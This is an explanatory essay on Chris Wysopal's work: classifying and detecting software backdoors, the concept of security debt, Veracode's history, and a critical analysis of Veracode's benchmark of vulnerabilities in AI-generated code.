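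Wysopal and Eng argued that running a program is a poor way to find most backdoors, because a backdoor usually responds only to a secret that the tester does not have. The code that checks for the secret, however, has to be in the program. Reading the source may not be enough either, because an attacker who controls the compiler or the download site can add a backdoor that exists only in the binary. They sorted known cases into four classes and suggested what to search for in each.

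| Class | Known case | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Special credentials | For seven years, Borland's InterBase database accepted the user name "politically" with the password "correct" | Fixed text that the program uses as a password or key |
| Hidden functionality | In 2007 an intruder altered the download of WordPress 2.1.1, a blogging program, so that a web request with an extra value could run any command | Values that the server reads but no form on the site sends |
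| Unintended network activity | In 2002 a doctored copy of tcpdump, a program for watching network traffic, installed a program that took orders from a fixed address, and hid that traffic from the user | Connections to fixed addresses; network functions in programs that should not need them |
| Manipulation of security-critical values | In 2003 someone tried to slip two lines into Linux that would have given an attacker full control of a machine | Code that sets a value where it should only compare it |

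The Linux attempt relied on one missing character. In the language C, `uid == 0` checks whether the current user is the administrator, who has full control of the system and whose number is 0, while `uid = 0` makes the current user the administrator. The attacker put `uid = 0` inside what looked like a harmless check. An analyzer can list every place where a program sets a value inside a check, but programmers sometimes do this on purpose, so a person has to review the list.

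Wysopal and Eng noted that people tended to find backdoors in open source code quickly, while those in binaries could last for years. InterBase fits this pattern, since its backdoor was discovered soon after Borland released the source. But they had only a handful of cases, and undiscovered backdoors can't be counted. They also based their searches on known backdoors and admitted that an attacker could disguise a new one. Veracode added the searches to its service anyway. "Our software doesn't know whether it's intentional," Wysopal said in eWeek's *Veracode Looks to Close 'Backdoors' in Code*. He wrote in *Backdoors in custom software applications* (Wysopal, 2010) that hidden commands were especially difficult to detect because someone first has to define which commands a program is supposed to have. Scanners miss authorization errors for much the same reason.

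### Security debt

By its twentieth anniversary in 2026, Veracode had identified over 229 million flaws and helped customers fix 148 million, leaving about a third unfixed. Wysopal called this kind of backlog "security debt."

He did not invent the phrase. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping hasty code to borrowing money, with the extra work it causes later as the interest. Others applied this idea of "technical debt" to security before Wysopal did. Secure Ideas' *Technical Debt* (2005) raised the question of how an auditor might measure a company's security debt, and Jarrett House North's *Technical Debt part II* (2008) used the term for decisions that Microsoft had put off in Windows.

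In 2011 Wysopal tried to estimate the expected loss from a breach by multiplying its likelihood by its cost. His example was a financial company with 100,000 customer records in an important application. In a Forrester survey, 62% of organizations had suffered a breach of a critical application within a year. Verizon's investigations suggested that SQL injection caused about a quarter of breaches through applications, which made the yearly likelihood of a SQL injection breach 15.5%. The Ponemon Institute put the cost at $248 per record. The expected loss from SQL injection was therefore 0.155 × $248 × 100,000, or $3,844,000 a year, which a manager could compare with the cost of repairs.

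The sum is almost certainly too high. Forrester's 62% was the chance that an organization would have at least one critical application breached, and most large companies have several. The calculation also assumes that the intruder gets every record. Wysopal himself called the reasoning "a little tenuous" and asked for better data.

In Shostack + Friends' *Fixes to Wysopal's Application Security Debt Metric*, Russell Thomas found a more basic problem with the metric. Wysopal had counted losses from breaches as the debt, but the debt is what the borrower has to repay, which here is the cost of fixing the code. Breach losses are the interest. Thomas was right, and the difference matters because a company can estimate the cost of repairs far more easily than the cost of a future attack. His other main objection was weaker. He calculated that five SQL injection flaws would count as five times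 the risk of one, although an attacker needs only one. Wysopal had not multiplied by the number of flaws. He meant to sort the numbers into bands, and one and five both fell into the lowest.

On a mailing list that March, Wysopal agreed that the precision "isn't there yet" and joked that this was his scientific way of saying "smoke and mirrors" (*Application Security Debt and Application Interest Rates*, Wysopal, 2011). But companies were already deciding what to spend on security without a model, and he thought a rough model could improve.

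Two years later he returned to the idea with Geer, this time without dollar figures. Ordinary bugs do harm by accident, but an attacker chooses when to exploit a vulnerability, so Geer and Wysopal (2013), in *Security Debt*, compared a vulnerability to a loan that someone hostile has bought and can call in at the worst moment. A company can roll the debt over by releasing new versions faster than attackers can study them, as Google did every few days with its Chrome browser, but then nobody has time to test a version before the next one replaces it. Or it can declare bankruptcy, as Microsoft did when it rewrote its web server IIS from scratch, after which reports of new vulnerabilities fell sharply. Some software is too widespread to replace, so its owners can only add more code, which gives attackers more to target.

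Geer and Wysopal also reported, awkwardly for Veracode, that among companies committed to improving, the security scores of the software it tested had barely changed in six quarters. They concluded that at some point a company is better off passing the risk on, through insurance or a market in which people bet on how often security failures will happen. That market would work as they hoped only if failures rose in proportion to the debt, which they assumed without testing.

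Veracode later adopted a cruder measure that it could calculate, and now counts a flaw as security debt once it has been open for more than a year. By that definition, 82% of organizations had security debt in 2026, according to Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026). The measure avoids guessing at the cost of a breach, but companies cannot use it to judge whether a repair is worth the money.

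### New owners and a new title

CA Technologies, a maker of business software, bought Veracode in 2017 for $614 million. The chipmaker Broadcom acquired CA the next year and immediately sold Veracode to the investment firm Thoma Bravo for $950 million. In 2022 another investment firm, TA Associates, bought it at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

Wysopal remained CTO under all of them until 2024, when he became Chief Security Evangelist. Veracode describes this as a public role in which he represents the company in the industry, argues for better security practices and maintains relationships with customers. Veracode's company history, *Our Story*, described him as "still CTO to this day" as late as December 2024, and a Foundry conference biography still gave his old title a year later.

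## Writing about AI-generated code, 2023–2026

Wysopal was still CTO when he began to speak about AI-generated code. This code is written by large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, including programs. The request for it can come from a person or from an agent, which is software that uses such a model to carry out a task by itself. In *From HAL to HALT*, a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, Wysopal started with his Senate testimony, then discussed security debt and finally models that write code.

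That week, Wysopal said that models imitate human programmers and so leave behind the same serious vulnerabilities, as Mitchell (2024) reported in *Code security leader says artificial intelligence mimics human errors but offers solutions*. He proposed using more AI to repair the code, which Veracode was training models to do, and called automated fixing "the only way to fix this". Tanium's *Can we really ignore GenAI's vulnerable code?* (2024), which drew on a briefing with him before the talk, added that people tend to trust generated code more than code written by a human, though it offered no measurement. He also spoke at that year's WeAreDevelopers World Congress, whose organizers say his research is about the risk of that trust.

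Veracode published its first test of AI-generated code in July 2025. Wysopal, by then the company's evangelist, explained the results that autumn on podcasts such as Strike Graph's *AI Coding Hype vs Reality* (2025) and Security Weekly's *The Upsides and Downsides of LLM-Generated Code*. On 19 October 2026, the technology site TechRadar published his article *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*. Much of what Veracode publishes on AI-generated code is unsigned, including an essay in the first person, so Wysopal may not have written all of it.

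### From copied flaws to automated repair

Wysopal traces flaws in AI-generated code to the models' training data. Public code contains good and bad examples, and models learn from both. *When AI writes code, who fixes the flaws?* (2025), a SecuritySenses video with him, gives this as the root cause. On the podcast from the security news site CyberScoop, he called for better training data.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives SQL injection as an example. Old public code contains many flaws like the online shop's, and a model tends to write what it has seen most often. The example is odd because models avoided SQL injection in 82% of Veracode's own tests for it, so they had evidently learned the fix as well as the mistake. Java fits the explanation better. Models passed only 29% of the Java tasks, compared with 57% to 62% in three other languages, and Veracode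 hypothesizes that they learned from too many old Java programs.

Security flaws are hard to notice in code that works. The online shop showed customers the orders they asked for despite its SQL injection flaw, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. According to Veracode, the share of generated code with correct syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to more than 95% in early 2026, while the share that passed its security tests stayed between 45% and 55%. Veracode partly blames competition among model makers over how quickly a developer gets working code. In 1998, Wysopal had said much the same about software vendors.

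The volume of AI-generated code is also a concern. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, AI writes roughly half of the code that programmers commit in organizations that have adopted AI coding tools. Humans have always written insecure code, but AI "turns insecurity into a throughput problem", according to Veracode's unsigned first-person essay *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control*. The essay describes a team that produces ten times more code but can't review or repair any more than before.

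SRLabs, a security consultancy, agrees about the bottleneck but not that AI makes code worse. It says AI makes it easier to produce changes that nobody on the team fully understands. It cites a figure that only 48% of people always check AI-assisted code before committing it, and advises readers to trust the direction more than the exact number. SRLabs also has a commercial interest, since it expects more demand for audits. Still, the bottleneck is the strongest part of Wysopal's case. Even if a model writes code no worse than a person does, twice as much code of the same quality contains about twice as many flaws.

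Wysopal concludes from this that repairs must be automatic too. That follows only if checking a repair takes less time than writing one, and checking can itself become the problem. In January 2026 the open source project curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted fewer low-quality reports and less work validating them. A tool that proposes thousands of repairs could create the same problem for a team unless most of the repairs are right.

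### Eighty coding tasks

Veracode's test gives a model part of a program and asks it to write a missing function from a comment describing what the function should do. The request does not mention security. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. Veracode's own static analysis tool then examines the code, and the security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the code avoids the flaw being tested.

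SQL injection is one of the four. Another is weak cryptography, where a program uses encryption that attackers can break. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a website to send hostile code to other people's browsers. If the online shop displays customers' reviews exactly as typed, a customer can post a review containing a small program, which then runs in the browser of everyone who reads it. In log injection, the attacker forges entries in a program's records. If the shop logs the user name with every failed login, someone can type a name that contains a line break followed by a false entry.

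| Type of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

The first report, Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks in Nearly Half of All Development* (2025), covered more than 100 models and found a vulnerability in 45% of cases. Veracode picked tasks that a programmer can complete either securely or insecurely. Most code offers no such choice, so the 45% figure does not apply to all AI-generated code. If one function in twenty in a company's software resembled these tasks, a 45% failure rate would mean that a little over 2% of the functions contained one of the four flaws.

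In Veracode's July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Wysopal was careful to say that models were failing "on nearly half of all tasks where security is needed". His company has been less careful elsewhere, stating in its spring update that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities". Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), a summary for executives, applies the July failure rate of 44% to half of a company's codebase.

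The headline figure also depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose. XSS and log injection make up half the tasks and, going by the table, about 85% of the failures. With only the other two types, the average pass rate would have been about 85% from the start. Log injection counts as much as SQL injection, although a forged log entry usually does less harm than a stranger reading every order in the shop. Some logging systems also neutralize line breaks themselves, so code that Veracode marks as a failure may be harmless in use.

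### Scores by model

In October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 72% and GPT-5 scored 70%, while most competitors had not improved. Veracode (2025) called this a breakthrough by a single provider. Both GPT-5 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and Veracode suggested that these steps act as an internal code review.

By July 2026 the average was 56%. Of the eleven new models in that round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 68% and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last with 50%. Underhill (2026) reported in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* that GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 62%. Models built for programming did no better than general ones (51% against 52%), and model size made little difference.

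On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, the first gain it considered meaningful. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. TechRadar covered the results the next day in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which led with the failures, followed by the two top-scoring models.

Veracode described 73% as a record that beat a previous high of 68%. But GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier, as Veracode had noted in its summary for executives in July. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the best score had risen by less than one task in a year.

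The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), a blogger who builds his site with Claude, pointed out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that Veracode had tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the gain may come from stronger models joining the list. He also found that the scores of the 18 models average 62%, but the scores for the four types of flaw average only 50%. He wondered whether the difference arose because Veracode had given some types more weight or more tasks.

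If the October test kept the design Veracode described in the spring, with 20 tasks for each type, weighting cannot explain the discrepancy. Models that passed 18% of the XSS tasks and 12.6% of the log injection tasks could not average more than about 58%, even with perfect scores on everything else. So the headline probably covers the 18 new models, and the table every model tested since the program began. July's figures have the same oddity, since coding models and general models both averaged less than the supposed overall average of 56%.

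In that case, the 18 new models must have scored somewhere around 35% to 45% on XSS to raise the average from 15% to 18%, because it also includes more than a hundred older models. They would still have failed about four in five log injection tasks. Either way, the leaders must have done better on the difficult flaws than the table suggests. A score of 73% means passing about 58 of the 80 tasks, and only 40 tasks concern SQL injection and cryptography, so at least 18 of the passes came from the 40 on XSS and log injection.

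GPT-5 Mini had already managed about as much in 2025. That counts against Veracode's claim, in the spring update, that current models are not built to follow data through a program and so cannot reliably prevent XSS and log injection. Wysopal made a milder claim about the October results. According to Vonk, he told TechTarget that a model has to identify which inputs come from users and where they go, and that the gains on XSS do not yet prove that it does. This is reasonable, since the usual fix for XSS is to call a function that displays text without running it, and a model can learn to do this without following any data. The test could not settle the matter, because a task that asks for one function reveals little about how a model handles data that passes through several files.

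### What the tests leave out

Veracode's summaries of the results give no score for human programmers on the same 80 tasks, so the test cannot show how replacing human code with AI-generated code affects a company's security. Veracode has remarked that following data through a program is difficult "even for humans", and Wysopal's starting point in 2024 was that models make the mistakes people make. The pass rates still support his warning against trusting generated code blindly.

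The tests also measure what models do when nobody mentions security. Veracode's *AI Coding Tools Are Creating a Security Gap We Must Close Immediately* advises companies to ask routinely for secure code and states that this improves the results, but doesn't state by how much. Vonk expects asking to help less with log injection, because the model would need to see the data's whole route. The size of the effect matters because if one added sentence prevented most of the failures, a company could fix much of the problem for free.

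Veracode also tested the models alone, without the tools, checks and human reviewers used in practice. Many developers now use agents, which can scan their own code and fix the flaws they find before a person sees it. The failure rate in the test may therefore be well above that of the code companies release. The test is still realistic for companies that accept a model's first answer.

Veracode sells tools for the problem it measures, including the scanner it uses to evaluate the code. The first recommendation in its July press release is to use Veracode Fix, its AI-powered repair tool. Vonk noted that the October results came with the conclusion that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without a scanner. He said this might be true but called the report "also a sales argument".

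The scanner can raise false alarms and miss flaws, as Wysopal acknowledged in 2011. False alarms would make the models look worse than they are, and missed flaws would make them look better. A pass also covers only the flaw the task targets, so the code could still contain an authorization error, which the test does not include. Having an outside team check a sample of the verdicts by hand would address much of the suspicion.

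Since February 2026 Veracode has also competed with one of the companies whose models it grades. That month Anthropic released Claude Code Security. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the tool looks for vulnerabilities with a model instead of fixed rules. Investors took the threat seriously, and shares in JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, fell nearly 25% on the day of the release.

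Veracode's commercial interest does not make its numbers wrong. The company published the October gain even though that weakens its sales pitch, and acknowledged that most of the improvement was in the easier part of the problem. Its repair tool is also evidence in the models' favor, because it depends on AI being able to write a secure version once a scanner has found the flaw.

### Old flaws, found faster

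In 2026 Wysopal also spoke about existing code. "We are compressing time," he said, meaning that AI now reveals in months the flaws that had built up over years. Security specialists had begun to call this prospect the "vulnpocalypse". According to Veracode's *OpenAI's Cyber Threat Warning*, the word was first heard at the [un]prompted conference and then spread at RSAC, a large industry conference.

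This seems to conflict with the claim that models cannot follow data through a program, because finding old vulnerabilities often requires doing so. Both can be true only if a model does much better when asked to look for flaws than when asked to write a working function. In that case, the low pass rates partly reflect what people ask for.

Veracode supports the warning with its figures on security debt, which includes only flaws that are at least a year old. The share of organizations with such debt rose from 74% to 82% in a year, and 60% had critical debt, meaning flaws both severe and easy to exploit. The figures cover only flaws that a scanner has already found, so they don't measure how many others an AI could discover. They also reveal little about AI-generated code so far, because most of it was too new to count, but they do show that companies were already falling behind on repairs.

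Wysopal opposes restricting powerful models to keep them from attackers. In the July press release he repeated that developers and defenders should have access to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos. He had once defended L0phtCrack in much the same way. According to Veracode, Anthropic had privately warned officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Wysopal's position therefore depends on defenders fixing flaws about as fast as attackers can find them.

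Organizations are slow to fix the flaws that Veracode finds. On average, they take 243 days to fix half of them, and 358 days to fix half of those in third-party components, which are code from other companies and open source projects. These delays are better evidence for automated repair than the pass rates, because they do not depend on who wrote the code. But third-party components account for 66% of critical security debt, and a company often has to wait for someone else to repair them.
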